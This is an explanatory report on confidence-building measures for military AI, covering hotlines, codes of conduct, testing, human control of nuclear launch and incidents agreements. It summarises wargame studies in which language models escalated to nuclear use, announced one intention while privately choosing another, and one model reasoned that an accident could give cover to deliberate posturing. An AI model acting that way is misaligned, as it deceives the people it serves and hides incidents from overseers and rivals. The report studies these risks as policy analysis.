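# Confidence-building measures for military AI: reducing the risk of accidents and escalation

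## What is a confidence-building measure, and which military AI risks is it meant to reduce?

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step that one or more states take, usually voluntarily, to make an unintended war less likely. CBMs work through communication, openness or agreed conduct, such as a direct line between two capitals, advance notice of a large military exercise, or a rule about how warships behave when they meet. Even hostile states can adopt CBMs, because neither side gains from a war it did not intend. The United States and the Soviet Union developed the practice during the Cold War. More recently, researchers have asked whether CBMs could also reduce the risk of unintended war from military artificial intelligence (AI), which includes programs that sift intelligence and recommend targets as well as software that steers uncrewed aircraft and ships.

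### Types of measure

The scholar Marie-France Desjardins sorted CBMs into four types. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre applied the list to AI in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Each type has a precedent:

- Information-sharing and communication, such as the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963.
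- Inspections and observers, such as the exchange of observers at military manoeuvres that European states accepted in 1975.
- "Rules of the road" for military operations, such as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the US and Soviet navies.
- Limits on readiness and operations, such as the agreements by which India and China restrict military build-ups along their disputed border.

Arms control restricts a state more than a CBM does. Under an arms control agreement, a state gives up developing, fielding or using a weapon, or using it in certain ways, whereas a CBM leaves the weapon in service and is meant to make its presence less dangerous. The UN talks in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons are an example of arms control. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a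 possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules.

Thomas Shugart, in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), gave a practical reason to put CBMs first. Autonomy is mostly software, so a drone that picks its own targets can look the same as one a pilot flies remotely, which would leave an inspector enforcing a ban with little physical evidence to check.

### From the hotline to AI

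The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. According to Horowitz and Scharre, both governments accepted that war might come but wanted it to start only by deliberate decision, not through an accident or a misunderstanding. In 1975 the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) formalised the concept in the *Helsinki Final Act*, which contains a "Document on confidence-building measures". They agreed, on a voluntary basis, to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead and to state the purpose, the area and the forces involved.

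In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) proposed these Cold War measures as a model for AI. They argued that states cannot be sure how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of warfare until they have fought with it, but that talking about it may help them learn sooner. They also thought the old measures would probably fail unless states adapted them to present conditions. In January 2021, Horowitz and Scharre published a list of specific measures, which they offered as ideas for study and not as recommendations.

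### How military AI could start an unwanted conflict

A conflict can escalate accidentally or inadvertently, without anyone wanting it to. Accidental escalation starts with a mishap, such as a collision or a software fault. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act whose effect the actor misjudges, as when a patrol meant to reassure an ally convinces a rival that an attack is coming. Horowitz and Scharre often use "inadvertent" for both. The two kinds of escalation need different remedies, because better testing prevents mishaps but does nothing about a well-tested system whose normal behaviour alarms the other side.

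Drones have already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East and South China Seas, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. A hypothetical encounter shows how greater autonomy could add to this risk. Suppose State A and State B claim the same stretch of sea, and A learns that B will soon patrol it with autonomous drones.

State A cuts short the trials of its own drone, which had six months left to run. Horowitz and Scharre call this a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each side hurries because it fears that the other will deploy first. Their evidence is historical and somewhat loose. Competition may have sped up the introduction of poison gas in the First World War, and in the Second World War, Germany moved money from proven weapons into jets and ballistic missiles that matured only after the war. These cases show states hurrying under pressure, but they don't show that haste caused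 an accidental clash.

On its third patrol, A's drone encounters a kind of sea haze that was absent from its training images, and it misclassifies B's unarmed surveillance drone as armed. Machine-learning systems often fail this way when conditions differ from those in their training data, sometimes after outperforming people in the laboratory. Armed forces have difficulty preventing these failures because the events they most need data on are rare.

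The drone then responds as programmed to an armed intruder, closing in and locking on with the radar that guides its missiles. A human pilot might have kept away, knowing that the two foreign ministers were meeting that morning. People can work from an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can set an order aside when it no longer makes sense. A commander who sends out a drone with fixed rules has chosen its response in advance, without being able to list every situation it might meet. So the misidentification was an accident, but the radar lock was inadvertent escalation, because State A chose that rule deliberately and did not foresee its effect here.

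State B's drone, following its own rules, responds to the radar lock by jamming and by summoning an armed drone, which A's drone treats as a second attacker. This sequence results from the interaction of two sets of rules, and neither side's programmers wrote it. Trading algorithms have produced similar spirals in financial markets. Because the drones react at machine speed, the exchange may be over before an officer on either side has read the first alert.

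State A's leaders now want to recall their drone, but the jamming has cut the link. One of the main reasons for making a drone autonomous is to let it work without a link, so this one carries on and fires. Human forces have also fought on after their governments wanted to stop. The Battle of New Orleans took place after the peace treaty of the War of 1812 was signed, because the news travelled slowly.

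State B has lost an aircraft and must decide whether State A intended to shoot it down. State A says that its drone malfunctioned, but it would say the same if it had ordered the shot. Governments have always had some doubt about whether a rival's forces acted on orders, and autonomy adds the possibility that no human intended the act. An agreed minimum distance could have prevented the radar lock, and a hotline that both navies trusted might help now.

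AI can also influence a war by informing the people who make decisions about it. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, distinguish automated self-defence, such as the drones, from decision-support systems, which supply predictions and recommendations but leave the choice to a human. US forces already use such systems in operations, most recently in Iran, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways in *AI Decision Support Systems*, and the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover them.

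One risk is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over one's own judgement. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, illustrates it with a case that involved no AI. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system showed an incoming American nuclear attack, but the watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. Developers would have to train an AI warning system on simulated attacks because they lack real examples, and an officer who had come to rely on the system might not overrule a false alarm.

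### What tests of current models add

Horowitz and Scharre wrote in 2021 that even the most advanced AI systems had "no ability to understand broad guidance". That still describes a drone that runs on fixed rules, but today's language models can work from broad guidance. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In one game, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 described its aim as preserving "alliance credibility while avoiding a conventional fight on the opponent's terms", and over 40 turns against a copy of itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. That is very close to defending a claim without starting a war. A rival navy has to deal with what the system does, even if language models only imitate understanding and judgement, as Erskine and Miller argue.

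Following guidance does not guarantee restraint, however. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession. GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other two models and rarely used nuclear weapons when there was no deadline, but with deadlines it used them in every game and won 75%.

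Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Both times that GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a lesser nuclear action and an accident escalated it. Claude also reasoned that its rival's ignorance could be useful, since its own accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Any CBM that involves a promise to report incidents has to overcome this incentive to conceal them.

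The 95% figure is weak evidence. It comes from only 21 games, and newer models have replaced all three players. Worse, the rules reward escalation. Each turn, territory shifts towards the side that chose the more severe action, and a side that gains enough territory wins. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the scenarios. No humans played, so we can't tell whether people would have behaved better under the same rules.

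A much larger study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 expert-written scenarios. It varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and actual use in under 2%. GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies, so the set-up probably explains much of the gap. A benchmark answer is one multiple-choice decision, while a game gives a model many turns in which it could use nuclear weapons, against an opponent that retaliates. The benchmark is limited because it gave the models no way to signal privately or ask for more information, and it has no human answers for comparison.

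The models' inconsistency should trouble a military planner more. When asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis prompts, and for 24% it chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Answers also varied with the country in the decision-maker's role. The average rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States, though Jensen and colleagues note that some of these differences may reflect real doctrine. The language a model reasons in can matter too. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nine-round history of a crisis and varied only the language, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

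These are tests of general-purpose models on text, and a system that a military has configured for its own use may behave differently. Still, they suggest a change to the 2021 argument. The fixed-rule drone did something its commander had not foreseen. A language model may interpret the commander's order correctly and still respond differently the next time it receives the same order, which makes its behavior hard for both the commander and the rival to predict.

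### Do accidents start wars?

There are serious reasons to doubt that any of this leads to war. Few major wars have begun by accident, as Shugart concedes, although the Cuban Missile Crisis came close. Losing a drone kills nobody, and a government can choose not to respond. Horowitz adds that there is still too little evidence on AI in nuclear forces to reach an empirical conclusion, and that awareness of the risks could make leaders more careful about where they use AI.

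Shugart replies that the United States and China would find it harder to let an incident pass than earlier rivals did. They would probably disagree about who caused it, since a clash would most likely happen in waters or airspace that China regards as its own and the United States regards as international. When he wrote, the two militaries were also making little use of direct links. His main point is the advantage of striking first. In naval warfare with missiles, the side that first attacks effectively tends to win, and a smaller fleet that lands a surprise salvo can become the larger one within minutes. China's land-based missiles would likewise do most damage to aircraft still on the ground and ships still in port. If either government believed that an attack had begun or was about to begin, it could lose the war by waiting to make sure.

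This makes an accident more dangerous but not more likely, and it applies mainly when leaders already fear an attack. The loss of a drone would probably bring a protest when tensions are low, but it could look like the start of a war when both fleets are at sea and expecting one. A CBM might then give two governments that still want to avoid war a way to check whether the loss was an attack, but, as Shugart also says, it cannot stop a government that has decided to escalate.

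## What could states agree about conduct, testing and nuclear weapons?

Horowitz and Scharre's 2021 list of confidence-building measures starts with broad ones that could apply to any military AI, such as public norms, talks between armed forces and codes of conduct. It then turns to more specific measures. Some address AI's technical limits, chiefly through better testing and rules for autonomous systems in contested areas, which might include marking the systems or keeping them out of certain zones. The last group covers nuclear weapons. Horowitz and Scharre advocated none of the measures, but governments have since adopted several. Most did so alone or with friendly states, which limits how well the measures can prevent a clash between rivals.

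### Codes of conduct

A code of conduct is a set of principles for how armed forces adopt AI. A state that signs one applies the principles to its own programmes and tells other governments how it does so. The code could reduce risk by giving cautious officials a document to cite when colleagues want to hurry, and by showing other states which dangers the signatory takes seriously.

The main example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and had revised by November. Steene and Jenks reproduce its ten measures with commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Endorsing states agree, among other things, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems, to train operators against automation bias, to test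 systems throughout their service lives and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. The Declaration is not legally binding. At the start of November 2023, 32 states had endorsed it. The total was 54 by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024), and Horowitz put it at 60 in 2026.

A rival learns little from a state's endorsement of the Declaration. Steene and Jenks explain that its transparency measure covers only a state's own defence personnel, so outsiders need not be able to audit anything. Endorsers also promise to publish "appropriate information" about what they have done, but each decides what is appropriate. China and Russia have not endorsed the Declaration, so it places no expectations on the forces that American ships and aircraft are most likely to meet in a crisis.

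China has at least attended the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands started in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, more than 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". China did not, mainly because of its language on human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the law and policy site Just Security. The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced REAIM (2026), a text titled *Pathways to Action*. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessment, robust testing and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security".

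Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed the A Coruña Declaration there, and the United States and China both declined, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Others signed later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 states, including three with nuclear weapons (France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom). RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, pointed out that it was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China supported.

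The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each would gain from shared restraint but fears that a less scrupulous enemy will exploit it. The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026) treats this as the main obstacle to agreement. CNAS raised a similar concern in 2021, warning that democracies tend to keep the agreements they sign, so a code that led them to hold back would expose them if others cheated.

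This is a strong argument against giving up a weapon, but it applies poorly to these documents because most of their principles describe testing, training and supervision that a competent military would want anyway. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, put more weight on politics. The Trump administration had unsettled its relations with allies, and governments unsure of their standing with Washington were reluctant to sign principles it might oppose. This seems to explain the fall in signatures better, although some states may also have disliked the detail in the 2026 text, which the organisers wanted to deal with implementation.

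American policy has changed. In late 2025 the United States joined Russia in opposing two UN resolutions on the risks of military AI. Horowitz and Kahn describe Washington as stepping back from leadership, and they refer to the Declaration's work to help other militaries as "previously done". The UN has not taken over that leading role. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that many international discussions in 2025 were still about terminology and key concerns. Horowitz and Scharre had warned of "forum shopping", in which states that dislike one negotiation start another, as they did over cyber operations. The same may be happening with military AI, since the Declaration, REAIM and the UN all cover similar ground.

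### Testing

Test and evaluation (T&E) is how a military checks that a system works safely before fielding it. Section 2 of the CNAS list contains four measures meant to stop states from cutting it short:

- Leaders publicly commit to rigorous testing, preferably while paying for the staff and test ranges it requires.
- Militaries publish their testing procedures but keep the results secret. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons, promoting the practice abroad without releasing the reviews.
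- States agree on common standards for what counts as adequate testing.
- Civilian scientists from rival states do AI safety research together. The model is the Apollo-Soyuz mission of 1975, a joint American and Soviet spaceflight.

These measures address the "race to the bottom" on safety. If State A believes that State B tests properly, A has less reason to cut short its own drone's trials, but it has to take B's word about the testing.

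States have made the most progress on public commitments, since rigorous testing is one of the Declaration's ten measures. They have also been somewhat open about procedures. The Pentagon put a Responsible AI Toolkit for its officials online in 2023, and the Declaration's endorsers set up a working group on testing and assurance led by the United States and Bahrain, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push for safer* (2024). Common standards are less advanced, and the institutions that would write them barely exist.

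Language models would make such standards harder to write. The models that Jensen and colleagues tested often changed their answers when asked the same question again. A test that asked each question only once would miss this, so a useful standard would have to specify how many times to repeat each scenario and how much variation is acceptable.

### Does better testing arm the rival?

The main objection to all four measures is that they could strengthen a rival. A rival that learns to test its systems well will have fewer accidents, but its weapons will also perform better in a war. Horowitz and Scharre say that a state must weigh the danger of accidents against the danger of a more capable rival, but they do not explain how.

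Suppose State B's drones meet State A's ships 200 times in a year, and each encounter carries a 1 in 100 chance of an accident. A should expect two accidents that year. If A's advice on testing helps B cut the rate to 1 in 1,000, the expected number falls to 0.2. If the encounters are independent, the chance of at least one accident in the year falls from about 87% to 18%.

Against that, A must set the harm that more reliable drones would do in a war that started for some other reason. Sharing is worthwhile for A when

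1.8 × *q* × *W* > *p* × *D*

where 1.8 is the number of accidents avoided, *q* is the chance that an accident leads to war, *W* is what that war would cost A, *p* is the chance of war from other causes, and *D* is the extra damage B's improved drones would do in it.

Suppose A would lose 100 units in a war, and one accident in 100 would start one. The left side is then 1.8 units. If the chance of war from other causes is 5%, A gains from sharing unless the better drones would add more than 36 units to its losses, over a third of what it would lose in the whole war. If that chance is 20%, the threshold drops to 9 units. If only one accident in 1,000 would lead to war, the thresholds are 3.6 and 0.9 units, and sharing starts to look unwise.

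So the case for sharing is good between states that fear an accident more than an attack, and it weakens as they come to expect a war. It also depends heavily on *q*, which nobody knows well because there are so few cases to estimate it from. The calculation may overstate both the benefit and the risk of sharing, because militaries want their weapons to work and will learn much of this for themselves. A's advice would then prevent fewer accidents but also give less away.

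A state can choose to share safety technology that does little to make another state's weapons more effective. Horowitz suggests looking for an AI equivalent of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon without making it more destructive, but concedes that nobody has worked out how to do this. A reliable way to shut down a malfunctioning drone would do little to improve its aim, whereas a method for finding errors in target recognition would make it both safer and more lethal. Civilian research raises the same problem, so Horowitz and Scharre recommend carefully defining the scope of any joint project.

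### Human control of nuclear launch

The 2021 list has two measures for nuclear weapons. In the first, nuclear-armed states would agree that a human must make every decision to launch. They could still use AI to analyse radar or satellite data, but they could not connect the AI to an automatic trigger. This would prevent a malfunction from leading directly to a nuclear strike.

Such an agreement would require states to give up the option of a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. There is a serious case for having one. If a state has a small arsenal and a capital that missiles can reach in minutes, an enemy might hope to escape retaliation by killing the few people who can order it. A dead hand removes that hope. It also lets the leaders wait when a warning is ambiguous, since the response will come even if they die. Without it, they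 may feel they have to fire first, or fire in response to what turns out to be a false alarm.

An automated launch system can also suffer a false alarm, with nobody in a position to stop it. A state can make retaliation more certain without removing people from the decision. By most accounts, the Soviet Perimeter system would have left the launch decision to people. If it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Britain uses a much simpler method, in which the prime minister writes a letter to each missile submarine commander with instructions in case London is destroyed.

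These alternatives require forces that survive the first strike, which a weak nuclear power may not have. The dead hand is therefore most attractive to the states whose false alarms are most worrying. Horowitz and Scharre argue that cheating would do little harm to the other parties, because most states would sign only if they already kept humans in control. This is reassuring, but it also means that the agreement would change few states' behaviour. Its main benefits would be to clarify existing practice and perhaps to open a conversation with newer nuclear powers.

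The principle of human control over nuclear weapons has wide support. According to Horowitz, China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. Putting the principle into a multilateral text has been harder. The first version of the Political Declaration had a provision on keeping AI out of nuclear weapons employment, according to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*, but the November 2023 version has none. China objected to the nuclear language at REAIM in 2024 and then joined President Biden in a statement on human control that November, so the wording or the forum probably mattered as much as the principle.

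### Uncrewed nuclear platforms

The second nuclear measure would bar states from putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or submarines that are designed to return. Missiles and torpedoes would still be allowed because they make only one trip. A crew can physically intervene if software fails or an intruder gets into the communications. The United States decided not to have its B-21 bomber carry nuclear weapons without a crew, and in 2021 Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed such a platform. They thought this would make a ban easier to agree on, since no state would have to dismantle anything.

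A state that doubts its ability to retaliate could see an advantage in uncrewed nuclear forces. An uncrewed submarine might hide for years, and an uncrewed bomber that refuels in the air might stay up for weeks, so both would be harder to destroy than forces that keep returning to base. Russian officers have discussed an uncrewed nuclear bomber. Russia has also been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years. Vladimir Putin described it in 2018 and announced a successful test under nuclear power in October 2025. The announcement doesn't show that Poseidon has entered service, and in 2026 Horowitz still described its existence and readiness as matters of controversy.

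The proposed ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms might not cover Poseidon. Horowitz calls it more a torpedo than a platform, and a torpedo makes a one-way trip. But Poseidon has most of the features that make uncrewed platforms worrying, including long periods at sea with a nuclear warhead and no crew. Negotiators would do better to limit how long an uncrewed nuclear weapon may be deployed than to base the ban on whether it is meant to return.

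### Confidence in a second strike

Horowitz's 2026 article offers a general explanation of which states would accept such limits. He argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. The United States can be more cautious. Russia, which sees its conventional forces as weaker, has more reason to experiment, and North Korea or Pakistan might be even more tempted. Autocrats may have another motive, because a machine will not disobey an order to launch.

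If that is right, asking an insecure state to renounce automation does not address its reason for automating. Its rivals might achieve more by not threatening its ability to retaliate. That would be harder if AI helped them track its mobile missile launchers and submarines. Horowitz doubts that it soon will, since an attacker would have to find all the launchers at once and hit them before they moved, and undersea drones have limited power and communicate poorly. But a government may act on a fear of being vulnerable even if the fear is mistaken. Horowitz's argument is also an untested prediction.

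### An exercise on AI in nuclear command

*AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence on how people might use such systems. ("NC3" stands for nuclear command, control and communications.) It describes a tabletop exercise run by the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, and sponsored by the US State Department. AI researchers and policy specialists played national security advisers in a crisis among four fictional countries. They first considered whether to bring AI into their nuclear command system, and then how to respond when an adversary did so. In later rounds the AI combined several streams of data, advised on decisions, came under attack and finally helped with targeting.

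The players trusted human sources of advice more than machine ones, although the exercise did not measure by how much. They worried that an enemy had corrupted the data and that the other side had skimped on testing. They fairly readily accepted a program for reducing casualties but were far more divided over one that estimated the risk of escalation. Some wanted to keep the AI running during the crisis to see how well it performed, but were not comfortable acting on its advice. The policy specialists struggled to judge the systems and tended to distrust whatever they found hard to understand, while the researchers asked whether the fictional AI was technically realistic.

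This is the opposite of automation bias, but it is not very reassuring. People at a workshop on the dangers of AI are already on their guard, while an officer whose warning system has been right every night for three years may not be. Wehsener and colleagues say the results would probably have been very different without the AI researchers, who knew which questions to ask.

The exercise is more useful on CBMs. Players saw that sharing test procedures could give both sides a common way to describe reliability, but that sharing too much would help the adversary. The technical participants thought states could agree on standards without revealing sensitive methods. Wehsener and colleagues grouped the resulting proposals into limits on use, common safety standards, better crisis communication, and education for officials, each with versions that take more or less effort. For communication, the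 proposals range from an ambassador's WhatsApp message about an AI incident to a hotline linking the American, Russian and Chinese presidents.

### Measures for AI companies

Private companies build the most capable models, so some of these measures need their cooperation. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on such measures. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the write-up by Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, proposes crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published documentation for models, labels on AI-generated content, joint red-teaming (in which testers try to make a system fail), and shared datasets and evaluations.

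Companies now practise several of these measures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish system cards or model cards with their major models, describing tests and known weaknesses. OpenAI and Google attach provenance data or watermarks to AI-generated images. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results, which is close to what the workshop had in mind, although both companies are American. A Chinese officer can read a system card, but it describes the public model, and the officer would need to know about the version that the Pentagon has adapted, connected to its own data and given a particular job.

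## How would an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems work?

Proposals for such an agreement start from the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 25 May 1972. The Soviet navy had grown quickly in the 1960s, and its ships and aircraft were meeting American ones at close range.

### What the 1972 agreement required

*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Raynova, 2016) sets out the terms. Ships had to keep clear of one another, avoid disrupting the other side's formations and leave a ship alone while it was launching aircraft or taking on supplies. They could watch the other navy only from a safe distance and without "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance". Neither side could aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes in a mock attack, shine lights at a ship's bridge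 or launch objects towards it. Pilots could not fly mock attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop anything hazardous near them.

Both navies also agreed to signal what they were about to do and to warn mariners of dangerous activities three to five days ahead. After a collision, they exchanged information through their naval attachés in Washington and Moscow. Delegations met every year to review how the agreement was working.

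INCSEA set no minimum distances, although a committee was supposed to study whether they would be practical. At American insistence, it also had no rules for encounters between submarines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The lack of distances would matter more today because a programmer has to turn "well clear" into a number, while a captain can judge what it means in a particular sea.

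### Its record, and later agreements

Collisions and near-collisions between the US and Soviet navies became rarer and less severe after 1972, according to Shugart's 2024 CNAS report, but they didn't stop. Some of the improvement may have come from the easing of relations between the two countries in those years.

The best-known later incident took place on 12 February 1988, when two American warships, the *Yorktown* and the *Caron*, sailed through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage. Two Soviet warships deliberately bumped them. Shugart treats this as a violation of INCSEA, but the agreement covered the high seas, and the dispute was over whether the Americans could enter coastal waters without permission. The two countries settled it the next year with a joint statement on the law of passage. INCSEA's rules of behaviour had done little where the two sides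 disagreed about who was allowed to be there, which is also the usual problem in the South China Sea.

The United States and China have had an agreement on maritime consultations since 1998, but dangerous encounters have continued. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the EP-3 to land on Hainan. In 2014 the two countries signed a memorandum on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, and both joined the non-binding Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES), which now has 21 members. Two of their warships narrowly avoided a collision in 2018, and in 2023 a Chinese warship passed close to an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait.

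Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, suggests that China deliberately makes American operations near its coast seem risky to discourage them. INCSEA depended on both navies wanting fewer accidents. If Shugart is right, the problem is not a lack of rules, because a navy that makes close passes on purpose would gain little from a ban on them.

The border agreements between India and China are slightly more encouraging. They did not prevent the deadly clashes that began in 2020, but the two sides mostly avoided firearms, as agreements from 1996 and 2005 called for, and fought with fists and clubs, which probably kept deaths down. Cooperation has since deteriorated further, and some Indian observers consider the agreements nearly meaningless because both sides break them so often.

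### Rules for machines

In their 2021 CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for military systems, especially in the air and at sea. It would not need to be legally binding, but states would have to put it in writing so that each side knew what to expect. The states would agree on how autonomous craft behave around foreign forces, share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult through military channels, possibly with a hotline for incidents in progress.

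The main attraction of such an agreement is that it would govern behaviour, which outsiders can observe. A passing ship's crew can see whether a drone kept its distance or gave way, even though they cannot read its code. In the earlier example of two drones in disputed waters, State B could have checked whether State A's drone obeyed a rule against coming within two miles, but not whether State A had kept a promise that the drone's image recognition was reliable.

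Being observable has a drawback, however. Shugart notes that a rival may provoke an uncrewed system just to see how its programming responds, and a published rule would give that rival an idea of what to try.

Kahn (2023), in *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare*, called for a similar Autonomous Incidents Agreement, with more emphasis on what happens after an accident. Governments have no established procedure for deciding who is responsible when an autonomous system causes one, and Kahn wanted a framework that would give them a way to back down. Kahn also thought the timing was good because the technology was becoming useful to armed forces while its eventual form was still open to influence. Writing rules early also carries a risk, however. Horowitz and Scharre point out that governments a century ago often foresaw the dangers of new weapons but wrote rules that did not fit the weapons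 as they developed.

### Rules that enforce themselves

No court is likely to punish a state for breaking such an agreement, so Horowitz and Scharre look for rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking. For instance, an army that kills soldiers who surrender gives other enemy soldiers a reason to fight to the death. The rule to drive on the right is an even simpler example, since a driver who breaks it is likely to crash.

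Prize law, which governed the capture of ships in wartime, shows how such rules can fail. It began in the 12th century and came to cover which ships a captain could attack, how ships identified themselves, when a captain could seize cargo and what he owed to the crew. Horowitz and Scharre compare captains to autonomous systems because captains at sea had to make these decisions alone.

Submarines could not follow these rules safely, because they had to surface to comply, and their target or an escort could then attack them. They were very effective if they stayed hidden. Governments tried to regulate submarines but failed to adapt the rules to them, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed in the First World War. Rules for drones could fail for the same reason. If a rule requires an armed drone to broadcast its position, its owner has a strong reason to switch off the transmitter once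 a war starts. An incidents agreement is therefore more promising in peacetime, or in a crisis short of war.

Horowitz and Scharre's main candidate for a stable rule is a "shoot-second posture", in which autonomous systems never fire unless someone fires at them. If every state followed it, no autonomous system would start a fight. A state could also announce the policy on its own, without an agreement, warning that its drones will return fire but won't fire first.

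A state's willingness to follow this rule depends on what it could lose. A navy can let an enemy fire first at a cheap surveillance drone. It may not accept the same risk for an uncrewed ship carrying dozens of missiles, because striking first is an advantage in naval warfare. The rule also needs a precise definition of an attack. State A's drone treated an approaching armed drone as an attacker, so it could have fired first without breaking a loosely worded version of the rule.

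### Marking and off-limits areas

States could also mark autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or a radio signal that shows how autonomous they are. Fighter pilots already do something similar when they tip a wing to show the missiles underneath. But a marking is easier to fake than a missile. A state might label a remotely piloted drone as autonomous to make other forces keep away from it.

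A mark showing a system's level of autonomy could mislead even if used honestly. Many systems switch between modes, which makes their level of autonomy hard to define. Operators have caused accidents by misunderstanding their own automated systems, and a foreign crew would have even less information. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misread could be more dangerous than no signal.

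States could also agree to keep autonomous systems out of certain places, such as demilitarised zones, airline routes or disputed waters. The areas where this would help most are also the hardest to agree on, because a government that keeps its forces out may seem to be giving up its claim. Shugart proposes a more modest version, in which either military could announce during a crisis that its uncrewed craft will operate unarmed in a certain type of area, without either government having to accept a permanent boundary.

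### What a rival can check

Shugart's design for the United States and China covers all uncrewed craft, whether autonomous or remotely piloted. With so little trust between the two governments, Shugart recommends concentrating on things that each can check for itself. The CNAS report sorts them roughly as follows:

| A rival can often check | A rival cannot readily check |
|---|---|
| Whether a craft visibly carries weapons, and which kind | Whether it carries nuclear weapons |
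| Its position, speed and altitude | How many craft are in the area |
| Whether it follows agreed rules in routine encounters | What it will do if someone attacks it or comes too close |
| Its markings and lights | Whether software or a remote pilot is in control |
| What it broadcasts, by comparison with other sensors | Who owns it, or whether a contractor operates it |

Several of the 2021 ideas do poorly on this test. A crew can see a light that means "autonomous" but can't tell whether it is accurate. Nobody can confirm a shoot-second posture without shooting at the system. A state could leave some of its drones out of a deployment notice. These measures might still help two governments that both want to avoid an accident, but they would do little to reassure a suspicious one. Shugart makes an exception to the principle by recommending a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft.

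Relying on observation may also make an agreement easier for China to accept, because watching a drone from a ship in international waters doesn't require access to anyone's bases. According to Shugart, China tends to think verification favours the stronger side and wants trust to come before inspections, while Western governments hope inspections will create trust.

### Gaps in the existing rules

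Existing agreements were mostly written for ships with crews. The 1958 Convention on the High Seas (reprinted in the East German law gazette *Gesetzblatt der DDR*, 1974) defines a warship partly as one "manned by a crew". The 2014 US-China memorandum uses definitions from the later UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and from CUES that seem to exclude uncrewed ships, as Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* explains.

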